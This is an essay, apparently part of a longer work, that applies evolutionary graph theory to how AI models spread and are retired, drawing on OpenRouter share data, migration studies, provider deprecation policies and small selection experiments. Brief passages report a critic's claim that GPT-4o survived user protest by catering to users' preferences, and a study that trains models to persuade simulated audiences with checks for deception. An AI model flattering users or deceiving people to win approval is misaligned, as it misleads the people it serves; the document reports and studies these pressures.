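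Direct sales, which bypass routers, hubs and marketplaces, are very large. OpenAI's own API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to a16z's *State of AI*, the investment firm's edition of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion in the first week of that December, so OpenAI's API handled about 11 times as many tokens per week. OpenRouter's weekly volume has since grown more than fortyfold, so the ratio may be quite different today.

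Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but chose downloads because they thought the router had a limited range of users and its figures were skewed towards models without an API elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues accept that OpenRouter covers only part of the market, since it leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own chat products. When they compared its growth with outside figures, they found that its token volume grew no faster than the total Google reports for all its products, but its paid revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers.

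OpenRouter's figures probably understate how concentrated the places in the replacement graph are, because so many of the customers they leave out use a chat product's default model. Each of these customers' accounts can be counted as a separate deployment, but a single decision-maker may choose the model for all of them.

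## How newer models take users from older ones

Few models on OpenRouter stay popular for long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the ten most used models of December 2025 existed in February of that year. But a model can lose share without losing users. Showing that one model displaced another requires data on individual versions over time, and preferably on the apps that use them. Zhang and colleagues' study of model depreciation has both kinds of data.

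### A weekly record of 358 versions

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the history of OpenRouter's rankings from 437 copies saved by the Internet Archive and, for the last 22 weeks, from OpenRouter's own data service. The record covers 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price. To measure capability, they fitted a statistical model to benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation. This put all versions on one scale, even though the benchmarks changed several times. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation across paid models.

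The study defines a frontier version as one whose capability at release is in the top tenth of all versions then on sale. It covers 62 of these, each followed for at least 26 weeks. Developers need a few weeks to install a new model, so the measurement starts in a version's fourth week. Twelve weeks later, the median frontier version had lost half its revenue share, and after twenty weeks it had lost three quarters. A regression that follows each version separately gives a slightly faster decline, of about 7% of the remaining share per week.

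OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the usual course, rising to 18% of paid revenue and then declining in steps as rivals released new models. A year after its launch, it had less than 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell more suddenly. It had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These rates describe buyers who can switch easily. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies, which have tested their software with a particular model version, to switch more slowly, and the AI companies' own chat products to switch at least as fast.

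Zhang and colleagues used archived OpenRouter pages to test whether apps moved to other models. The pages list the ten models that each of 277 apps used most. A version's share of these apps' tokens can fall because apps move their work to other models, or because the apps that rely on it grow more slowly than the rest. For 77 frontier versions in their first half-year, changes within apps accounted for 116% of the fall. Differences in growth between apps accounted for −16%, because the apps that relied on older versions grew slightly faster.

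This is good evidence that models lose share within deployments, but it is not an exact count of replacements, because many coding agents let their users pick the model. If an agent's new users choose the latest model while its old users keep the previous one, the older model's share of the agent's tokens falls without anyone switching.

### Rivals and successors

To investigate the cause of the decline, Zhang and colleagues worked out which models gained the share that each version lost. They could not identify the cause by comparing weeks with and without a rival's release, because almost every week had one. The four leading models they examined closely each faced between 48 and 74 releases of comparable rivals over their lifetimes.

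The method assumes that a new model takes the same proportion of every existing model's share. Its baseline is the group of versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. If these versions are as attractive as before, any fall in their combined share measures how much the competition has improved. The share lost by any other version can then be divided among the models that gained.

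On this accounting, newer versions from other developers took 84% of the token share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. These figures are averages over only the 28 versions still on sale after a year, and the 95% interval for the rivals' part runs from 63% to 112%. It can exceed 100% if the version itself becomes more attractive. The rivals' part falls to 68% if a frontier version must be in the top tenth of that week's releases, and to 53% if the yardstick versions must be at least a year old. Rivals are the largest cause in each case, but the size of their part is less certain than the main estimate suggests.

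Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined daily token counts around three releases in early 2025 and reached a seemingly different result. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users within weeks without a visible drop in the use of other models. Demirer and colleagues later confirmed that users of new Sonnet models came mainly from older Sonnet models.

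Part of the difference lies in what the studies measured. Fradkin looked at the number of tokens over a few weeks, and Zhang and colleagues at shares over a year. In a market growing about twelvefold a year, a rival can reduce GPT-4o's share without reducing its token count. The assumption of proportional losses also matters, since it rules out a successor that draws mainly on its predecessor. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed it, the part taken by a developer's own newer versions rose to 36%, while the rivals' part fell only to 79%. (The two add up to more than 100% because the older version now gains appeal relative to its siblings, which offsets some of the loss.)

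Whether a successor counts as a competitor depends on what is treated as a variant. If each version is a variant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet displaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but if the whole Claude family is one variant, apps that moved from one to the other did not change variants. Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer in 106 of 116 weeks, but each of its versions that led the market soon lost the lead.

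### A buyer who sometimes reconsiders

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a model of how buyers choose. In any week, a buyer keeps the current version with probability ρ and reconsiders with probability 1 − ρ. A buyer who reconsiders compares everything on sale and picks version i with probability

wᵢ / (sum of w over all the options), where wᵢ = exp(θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ + other traits).

Here kᵢ is the version's capability and pᵢ is its price. θ and λ measure how strongly each affects the choice. The other traits include speed, how much text the version can handle at once, and who made it. Buyers do not all pick the version with the highest w because each also has their own reasons, which the model represents as random.

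The estimate of θ is 2.74, so one standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's weight w by about 15. If two versions differ by half a standard deviation and are otherwise the same, the developer of the language tutor will choose the better one about 80% of the time. If the better one costs twice as much, this falls to 71%, using the main estimate of 0.69 for λ. The effect of price is much less certain than that of capability, because a version's price rarely changes once it is on sale. Other methods gave values of λ up to about 2.

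The estimate of ρ is 0.88, so roughly 12% of buyers reconsider in a given week. Half the effect of a change in the models on sale arrives within about five and a half weeks. The equation behind this estimate is

ln sᵢ(this week) = ρ ln sᵢ(last week) + (1 − ρ) ln sᵢ*,

where sᵢ* is the share the version would have if everybody reconsidered at once. It averages the logarithms of the shares, whereas adding up individual buyers would average the shares themselves. For a version with 20% of the market and an s* of 5%, the equation predicts 16.9% a week later, while individual buyers who reconsider at this rate would leave it with 18.2%. The 12% is therefore only an approximation.

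Buyers don't reconsider their choice of model every week, because switching means testing the new version on their own tasks and adapting their software to it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of requests for open-weight models, found old and new versions in use side by side. It suggests that a version that has passed an app's tests and cost checks can stay in place after stronger ones appear, but notes that a single snapshot cannot prove this. Price differences also suggest that buyers are slow to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. The leading American labs later lost share, which suggests that the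 work of switching delayed the move to open models but did not prevent it.

The capability estimate gives the relative fitness r used in evolutionary graph theory. When two versions with the same price and other traits compete for one place, r is exp(θ × the difference in capability). A lead of only 0.035 standard deviations gives an r of 1.1. The frontier advances by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so it moves that far in twelve days. A version at today's frontier is about twice as likely to win a place as one that was at the frontier three months ago.

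Fitness differences in this market are therefore much larger than the 10% in the earlier examples, but they don't last. A version that enters with an r of 2 against the residents has an r below 1 against the frontier versions that follow it. The choice model implies that if a version stays fixed while its rivals keep up with the frontier, its share s falls at the rate θ(1 − s)g, where g is the frontier's rate of advance. With the estimates above, this rate is 2.78 log points a year, which halves a share in 13 weeks. The observed halving time is twelve weeks. Zhang and colleagues estimated θ by comparing versions with one another, not from their decline, so this agreement is a real test of the model.

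### Programming, role-play and translation

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, which let Zhang and colleagues run a stricter test. They estimated θ separately for each use and predicted how fast a frontier version should lose its share of that use's tokens. The table shows their rates as the time a share takes to halve.

| Use | Part of classified tokens | θ | Predicted halving time | Observed halving time |
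|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 3.0 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 2.1 | 17 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 1.7 | 18 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 2.2 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 1.6 | 22 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.8 | 22 weeks | No decline |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.5 | 63 weeks | 37 weeks |

The predictions are close when averaged over the twelve uses. Programming has the strongest response to capability and the fastest decline. It makes up half the traffic, so it largely determines the rate for the whole platform. A coding agent fails if its model writes code that does not run, so its users have good reason to want the most capable model available.

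The formula fails most clearly for translation. This is partly because new versions keep gaining translation users for most of their first year, so the measurement mixes a long rise with the decline that follows. Measured from each version's peak, the share falls at about a third of the predicted rate. Old versions also stay in use much longer for translation. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens.

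Demirer and colleagues found that translation customers use the least capable models of any group, at just $0.17 per million input tokens, so an older model may be good enough for them. But when they do choose a model, capability matters to them about as much as it does to science customers, among whom shares halve in 15 weeks. The main difference may therefore be that translation customers reconsider their choice less often. Zhang and colleagues estimated a single ρ for the whole platform, so their results can't confirm this.

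The seven months for role-play describe only frontier versions. Much role-play runs on small fine-tunes made by volunteers, most of which Zhang and colleagues could not match to benchmark scores. The study that a16z and OpenRouter published in December 2025 shows how large this use was. Role-play made up about 52% of all tokens that open models handled, more than twice the part that went to programming. Nearly 60% of role-play tokens were for role-playing games, and 15.4% were for adult content. (The web edition by a16z and OpenRouter defines adult content as a separate category, so the size of role-play depends partly on the edition.)

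Role-play also shifted from closed to open models during 2025. Closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May and 42% by late autumn, while open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. The study suggests that role-players like open models because they have fewer content filters and are easier to customise. If so, capability benchmarks miss much of what makes a model suit role-play, and a slow decline in the use of frontier versions doesn't mean that selection is weak.

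### Early users who stay

The a16z study also grouped users by the month they started using a model and measured how many returned in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. But about 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. For GPT-4o Mini, only the users who arrived at its launch in July 2024 stayed in large numbers. No group of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick users did. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and then returned, perhaps after trying alternatives.

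a16z calls this the "Glass Slipper" effect. The idea is that some customers have a task that no model can do well enough, and they try each new release until one fits. They then build their software around it and have little reason to move. Later customers arrive when several models can do the job, so they are less attached to any of them.

This explanation is plausible, but the data do not show what tasks these users had, and the model's age is a simpler explanation. Users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May had about four months before Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to spread at the end of September, while those who started in August had about one month. The later group would leave sooner even if both groups were equally attached to the model.

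The measure also favors the older model because it counts users as retained if they come back at all, even if they now send most of their work elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them. A retained user may therefore have already replaced the older model as their main one and use it only occasionally.

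Even so, the 40% is evidence of how often people reconsider. If every buyer had a 12% chance of reconsidering each week, only about 6% would go five months without reconsidering. The other users who stayed must either have reconsidered and chosen the same model again, or reconsider much less often than the average buyer. If they chose it again, fitness helps a model keep its place as well as win new ones. If they rarely reconsider, some places hardly ever open, however good the newcomer is. Retention figures can't separate these explanations, because a user who reviews the alternatives and stays is counted the same as one who never checks.

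### What counts as a death

Model versions on OpenRouter typically lose almost all their share before their providers announce their retirement, and the median version has only 2.5% of its peak share left by then. The new model also arrives in an app before the old one leaves, which looks like birth-death updating. A frontier version typically becomes one of an app's ten most used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, and its share of the app's tokens peaks about four weeks after it enters.

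The choice model of Zhang and colleagues has the opposite order. Each week, some buyers are picked at random, regardless of which version they use, and choose again among all the versions on sale by capability and price. If reopening the choice counts as the death of the old model, this is death-birth updating, except that a buyer can keep the current version. Theorists call this variant imitation updating.

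Both descriptions fit the same events. They differ in whether "death" means the end of the provider's service or the moment a buyer becomes willing to switch.

On a star, the prediction can reverse depending on what counts as a death. If only retirements count, and shares roughly track places, at most about one in forty of the places a version held at its peak changes hands because of a death. In Dew and Overton's model, a star of 100 apps stops amplifying selection when that fraction reaches one in fifteen, so it would still amplify here, but a star of more than about 760 apps would not. If every reconsideration counts as a death, all replacements begin with one, and the star of 100 apps suppresses selection. The suppression is somewhat weaker if the current model is allowed to compete, because a newcomer with r = 1.1 on a leaf then survives 52% of its reviews against a resident model at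 the centre.

The two descriptions differ in what makes a buyer reconsider. If the tutor's developer reviews the available models every quarter, the place opens on schedule whether or not a good newcomer has appeared, as in death-birth updating. If the developer looks at alternatives only after reading about an impressive release, the newcomer's quality partly determines whether the place opens at all, which is closer to birth-death updating.

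The OpenRouter data give only weak evidence on whether buyers review their choice of model when a rival is released or at regular intervals. The average version lost about 23% of its share in the four weeks after a comparable rival's release, and 21% in four-week periods with no such release nearby. This small gap seems to favour regular reviews, since we would expect a larger one if releases prompted most reviews. But there were only 310 quiet periods, most of them for versions far from the frontier, and buyers were probably still moving to models released earlier.

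The size of the losses doesn't distinguish between the two rules either. Under both, a more capable new model should take more users from older ones, but Zhang and colleagues found no such relation over eight-week periods. Each period contained about three comparable releases on average, so they could not isolate the effects of any one release. OpenRouter's records of individual accounts could provide a better test. The number of accounts that test a new model should be fairly steady from week to week if users review their choice of model regularly, but should jump after a strong release if releases prompt those reviews.

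The order makes little difference to selection when developers choose freely on a router. Every model on sale can compete for every place that opens, so the population is close to fully mixed and the two rules barely differ. (Neither rule fits exactly, because buyers pick from a list instead of copying a neighbour.) The order matters much more if a default fills the place, as when a developer leaves the choice of model to the Auto Router.

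## What happens when a provider retires a model

When a provider retires a model, every app still using it on the provider's platform loses it. If the provider also chooses the replacement, the apps resemble the leaves of a star graph under death-birth updating, where only the centre can fill a vacant leaf because it is the leaf's only neighbour.

### Notice periods and named successors

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released Claude models. Both companies email affected customers, name a replacement for nearly every model, and reject requests to a model after its retirement date.

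A model can remain available to some users after its provider shuts it down. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using an old model. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, sets its own retirement dates, so a version can stay available on Bedrock after it is removed from Anthropic's API.

Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, but it keeps their weights and hopes to make past models public again someday. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, in January 2026. The process includes a structured interview with the model about its retirement. Keeping the weights makes extinction reversible, unlike in the Moran process, where a variant with no copies left can never return.

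Google used to give stable models an "earliest" shutdown date and later a firm one. In autumn 2026 it began redirecting requests to a successor model instead. When Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October, eight weeks after its release, it started sending that model's requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows the same arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 December. Gemini 4 Argon will follow on 15 December, nine weeks after its release. Developers don't have to choose a replacement, but they pay the successor's prices. Their apps keep running unless the successor rejects an old setting.

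### The shutdowns planned for October 2026

OpenAI carried out its October shutdowns on schedule. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported on 27 October that the company had switched off several old models on 23 October. endoflife.date, which tracks when companies stop supporting products, lists o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo among them. GPT-4 had been available for three years and seven months.

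Google changed its retirement dates for Gemini models more than once. Its *Gemini deprecations* page gave June 2026 as the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the summer, the expected date was 20 October, according to a list compiled from providers' pages in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026). In September, Google said it would serve the 2.5 models "until further notice", but only to customers who had already used them. Six weeks later it announced the December redirection. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* also record a delay for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2 October to March 2027.

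During the restricted period, Gemini 2.5 Pro could keep its existing places but gain few new ones. In the theory's terms, Google had lowered the model's birth rate without yet causing any deaths.

Anthropic had promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 until at least October 15 but had not planned to retire it that month. The model was still active in early December.

Providers sometimes give less notice than they promise. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, while its stated minimum for generally available models is six. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list of shutdowns gives no reason. One user complained in the title of an OpenAI Developer Forum thread that the shutdown comes without the required notice.

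### Who is still using the model by then

Most use of a model moves elsewhere long before its provider stops serving it. Zhang and colleagues found that developers announce a version's retirement a median of eleven months after release and stop serving it after sixteen. By the announcement, the version's market share has fallen to a fortieth of its peak. Because the market grows about twelvefold a year, that smaller share could still bring in roughly a fifth of the version's peak revenue, so a retirement can affect many customers.

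The best evidence on what these customers do is in Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026). Kim searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for commits (recorded code changes) that replaced a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model or service, and found 22,555 made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim then matched them to the providers' published dates and removed those that moved towards the retired model. This left 5,139 commits in 4,544 projects, and 3,933 of those commits concerned models or services that had already shut down.

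Two graduate researchers then independently labelled a sample of 300 commits. They agreed closely on five of the six questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 to 0.95. (This measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.) They judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. Many of the others just updated a list of models or some documentation.

False matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown, so Kim reweighted the results to correct for them. This raised the estimated share of migrations made after the shutdown from 72% to 82% (95% interval: 79% to 84%). The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the migrations made after the shutdown, 9% came within a week of it and 55% within three months.

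The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying. Repairs after a shutdown made up roughly a third of all migrations. Some failures went unnoticed because the app's code turned the error into a normal-looking result, as in one app for identifying breeds that returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

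The 82% covers only apps that still used a model near its retirement. Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement, so developers who had left earlier for a better model aren't counted. If 2.5% of a version's peak share remains at the announcement and 82% of that moves only after the shutdown, retirement forces out about 2% of the peak. Retirement could force out a much larger fraction of deployments, because a neglected hobby project counts as one deployment but sends very few tokens.

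The method may also make developers look later than they are. It finds only migrations whose commit message names the old model. A well-prepared developer who keeps the model's name in a setting outside the code can switch without making a commit.

### Sixty days or a year

Late migration was most common after Anthropic's short notices. The table groups the twelve retirements for which Kim gives both a notice period and a late share. It uses the late shares from before the correction for false matches, and the averages weight each retirement equally.

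| Notice | What the provider retired | Range of late shares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–114 days | Six sets of Claude models | 79–98% | 89% |
| 179–234 days | Five sets of OpenAI models | 59–97% | 77% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14% | 14% |

In Kim's regression, making the notice period 2.7 times as long reduces the odds of a late migration by about three quarters. That estimate probably depends heavily on the Assistants API, the only case with a year's notice. It was a service for building AI assistants rather than a model, and developers had to rewrite code to leave it instead of changing a model name, which may have led them to plan ahead. Six to eight months' notice for models helped much less. GPT-4's vision preview had six months' notice, and 97% of migrations from it were late.

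The timing of the commits also shows whether the shutdown itself made developers move. In the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, developers made these commits at 25 times the weekly rate of the previous two months. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the number stayed between 23 and 29 a week from February through July 2026, with no jump after Google's shutdown on 1 June. We would expect a steady rate if developers reviewed their models on their own schedules. Kim notes that Google may instead have shut the model down gradually, or that few of the sampled projects may have depended on it.

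### Who fills the empty place

The commit message names the new model in 2,236 of the migrations from models already shut down. Of these, between 68% and 74% stayed with the same provider, usually on its designated successor. About 8% switched to another provider, and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers were no more likely to switch when the commit mentioned a breakdown, with 7% switching in either case.

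A provider's own models do much better after a retirement than when users switch freely. About 70% of apps stayed with the provider after it retired a model. Zhang and colleagues found that when users switched freely on OpenRouter, a developer's newer versions took only 14% of the share that its frontier versions lost, or 36% under a looser assumption.

Much of this gap may come from differences between the customers rather than from the retirement. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a rival. Only 3% of the migrations in Kim's sample were in code that already used a router or a similar layer. The other developers might need a new account and new code to leave their provider. Even among developers who migrated before the shutdown, only 13% switched provider, compared with 7% of those who migrated afterwards.

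The replacement a provider recommends can change after it retires a model. Anthropic's page now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company retired about eleven months before Sonnet 5.5 came out. Kim found that developers had typically moved to Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. A developer who fixes an app a year after the retirement may therefore switch to a different model from one who fixed it immediately, even if both follow the provider's advice.

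When a provider retires a model, the migration looks more like a one-way broadcast from the provider to its own customers than a funnel. Kim calls retirement a "forced upgrade funnel", but a funnel in evolutionary graph theory has return arrows, which retirement lacks.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can sometimes delay a retirement. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from the product. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored it. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

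In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts made with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified them with a language model. Many users valued a relationship or a way of working they had built up with GPT-4o. Others questioned whether its replacements were adequate or whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

Users who chose the restored model sometimes got replies from a different one. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the product could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

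On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. They protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its date. The first protest had kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. According to OpenAI, business and education customers could use the model in Custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) until 3 April. Two dated versions remain in the API until January 2027.

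The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to their personality. If so, users influenced the default model that OpenAI later gave everyone, and some of what they liked about GPT-4o may have carried over to its successors even though OpenAI retired it.

VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that users resisted GPT-4o's retirement because it had become so good at catering to their preferences. If so, in the theory's terms, its agreeableness lowered its death rate, and fitness affected deaths as well as births. The six-month reprieve is consistent with this, but it is only one case. Posts under a campaign hashtag don't measure how common such attachment was among ordinary users.

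Developers have made similar requests for other reasons. On OpenAI's forum, they have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until another model behaves the same way, and to keep two speech models because customers know the models' voices. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI still planned to retire all three in January.

### Weights that users already have

A provider can stop serving an open-weight model through its API and delete the model's hub page, but copies that other people have downloaded still work. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore treated open-weight models as having no retirement date.

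A model's retirement matters to researchers who need to repeat an experiment with the same model. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of those that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% relied on at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. Researchers can in principle still repeat experiments on open-weight models, as long as somebody keeps the files.

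Deleting a model from a hub stops new downloads from that page. An app with a saved copy of the weights keeps running, but one that downloads them each time it starts on a new machine will fail until its developer finds another source. There may be several sources, because quantized copies, fine-tunes and merges have their own pages, and the original files may be on another hub. Adapters are more vulnerable because they don't work without the base model.

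Deletion therefore mainly slows a model's spread and removes few existing copies right away. It would limit a harmful model's reach most if the hub acted before many people had downloaded the model.

Apps that pay a hosting company to run open weights can lose access when the company drops an unprofitable model, but their developers can move to another host or run the same weights themselves. Developers who use a closed model usually can't do either. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down. The service ended on 24 September 2026, and endoflife.date lists no replacement.

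A fine-tuned model on a hub is a separate file that can remain available after its parent's page is removed, but when OpenAI shuts down a base model, every fine-tuned version of it stops working too. Kim found that the median migration added 693 lines of code in apps with fine-tuned models, compared with six in apps that only sent prompts.

### Retirement as death-birth updating

Retirement fits the death step of death-birth updating fairly well. In most of the migrations Kim studied, the provider had switched off the old model before the developer changed the code to use a new one. The gap often lasted weeks, whereas the theory assumes that a neighbour fills an empty place immediately.

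The birth step fits less well, because it assumes that neighbours compete by fitness for the empty place. A named successor faces little competition, and under Google's redirection it faces none until the developer reviews the choice. This matches a leaf on a star graph, which has only one neighbour that can replace it. Users' preferences then matter only if the provider considers them when it designs or chooses the successor.

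Redirection also makes the order of events almost meaningless, because the old model's last answer and its successor's first can be moments apart. We could equally describe the provider's new model as overwriting the old one, as in birth-death updating. The choice of rule has little effect here, since a one-way broadcast suppresses selection under both.

Retirement differs from both rules because it causes many deaths at once. It removes a version from every app on the provider's own platform on the same day, and the date depends largely on the version's age. The four Claude models that Anthropic retired between June and November 2026 had all lasted twelve to fourteen months. A closed model that filled every place would eventually lose them all, so its fixation could only be temporary, a limit that doesn't apply to open models.

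Retirement probably has little effect on selection on a router. If a version has only 2% of its peak share left when it is retired, customers have already moved the other 98% by choice, even if the provider's successor takes all of the remainder. Customers who call one provider's API directly have less freedom, and users of a chat product's default have the least. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it on a given day. Many of the others had probably never decided to leave it, because OpenAI had changed the default for them.

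## Controlled experiments on selection among AI agents and on ranked lists

Price, publicity, defaults and quality change together on real platforms, so market data rarely show which trait made a model spread. An experiment can hold everything constant except the rule that decides what survives. Researchers can also repeat it many times from the same starting conditions, which helps test a theory that predicts probabilities.

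### Twenty agents that differ only in their prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a population of agents that meets Lewontin's three conditions by design. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

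In two of the three conditions, agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The conditions differed in what happened next:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each token of output cost one unit and wrong answers cost nothing.
- In the neutral runs, there was no money. The program removed two random agents each round and replaced each with an altered copy of another random agent.

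In the two markets, an agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that agent's prompt for the replacement agent. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, and neither they nor the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules. The population could therefore change only through which prompts survived and how Claude altered them.

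At the start, agents lost about the same amount per round in both markets. An agent that is right 37% of the time, the starting average, loses about 215 units a round in the accuracy market, and one that writes 309 tokens loses 209 in the token market. Either agent goes bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent must be right 80% of the time in the accuracy market or write no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

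The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founders with descendants in the last round | 5.1 of 20 | 1.3 of 20 | 6.7 of 20 |
| Agents descended from the most successful founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

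Each market produced the trait it rewarded. Late prompts in the accuracy market told the agent to work step by step and double-check its calculations. In the token market, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator".

The token market's agents ended up wrong nine times out of ten, although they gained nothing by being wrong, because Claude needs to write out its working to get such problems right. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral runs, so the link did not depend on selection. Biologists call such traits correlated, and selection on one also changes the other. A platform's prices could therefore change a trait that nobody is paying for. Pilgrim and colleagues expect this mainly where customers don't check the work, since customers who check would drop a calculator that is usually wrong.

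### What the neutral runs reveal

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral runs, about half as much as in the accuracy market, where it rose from 37% to 94%. With only ten runs, the rise in the neutral runs could be chance (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). But Claude may also tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would raise accuracy without any selection, much as copying on Hugging Face changes licences in one direction. In that case, selection would explain only part of the rise in the accuracy market.

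The markets themselves still had clear effects. Final accuracy was higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral runs (p = 0.041) and much lower in the token market (p = 0.005). Token use was also lower in the token market. It was higher in the accuracy market, but that difference could be due to chance.

The neutral runs also show how many founding lineages are lost by chance. After 48 random replacements in a population of 20, about six founders should still have living descendants, close to the 6.7 observed. The token market had almost as many replacements, yet in eight of its ten runs all the final agents descended from one founder. By chance alone, that would take more than 350 replacements on average. No single variant reached fixation in these runs, because Claude altered the prompt at every copy. The accuracy market kept more founders than the token market, probably in part because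 it had fewer than half as many bankruptcies.

Every run began with 20 equally common lineages, so the concentration resulted from selection. A high market share for one family of AI models could arise the same way, so it does not by itself show that a platform's structure strengthens or weakens selection.

In the theory's terms, the two markets follow a death-birth rule in which fitness affects both steps, because unprofitable agents go bankrupt and profitable ones fill their places. Any of the five most profitable survivors can fill any empty place, so the population is close to fully mixed. The experiment shows that selection among AI agents can be fast, but it can't show how a star or a one-way broadcast would affect that selection. It covers only one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues partly tuned its settings in a pilot. They present it as one set of conditions sufficient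 for AI agents to evolve, not as an estimate of how fast agents evolve elsewhere.

### Training on what an audience prefers

Selection can also happen inside a company, before a model reaches any platform. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

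For each of 1,024 items per task, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms.

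The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of these contests. In the one case tested with real people, they also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). If app developers chose models by such contests, a win rate of 57.5% would correspond to a relative fitness of 1.35. One copy of the trained model would then take over a fully mixed population of 100 apps 26% of the time.

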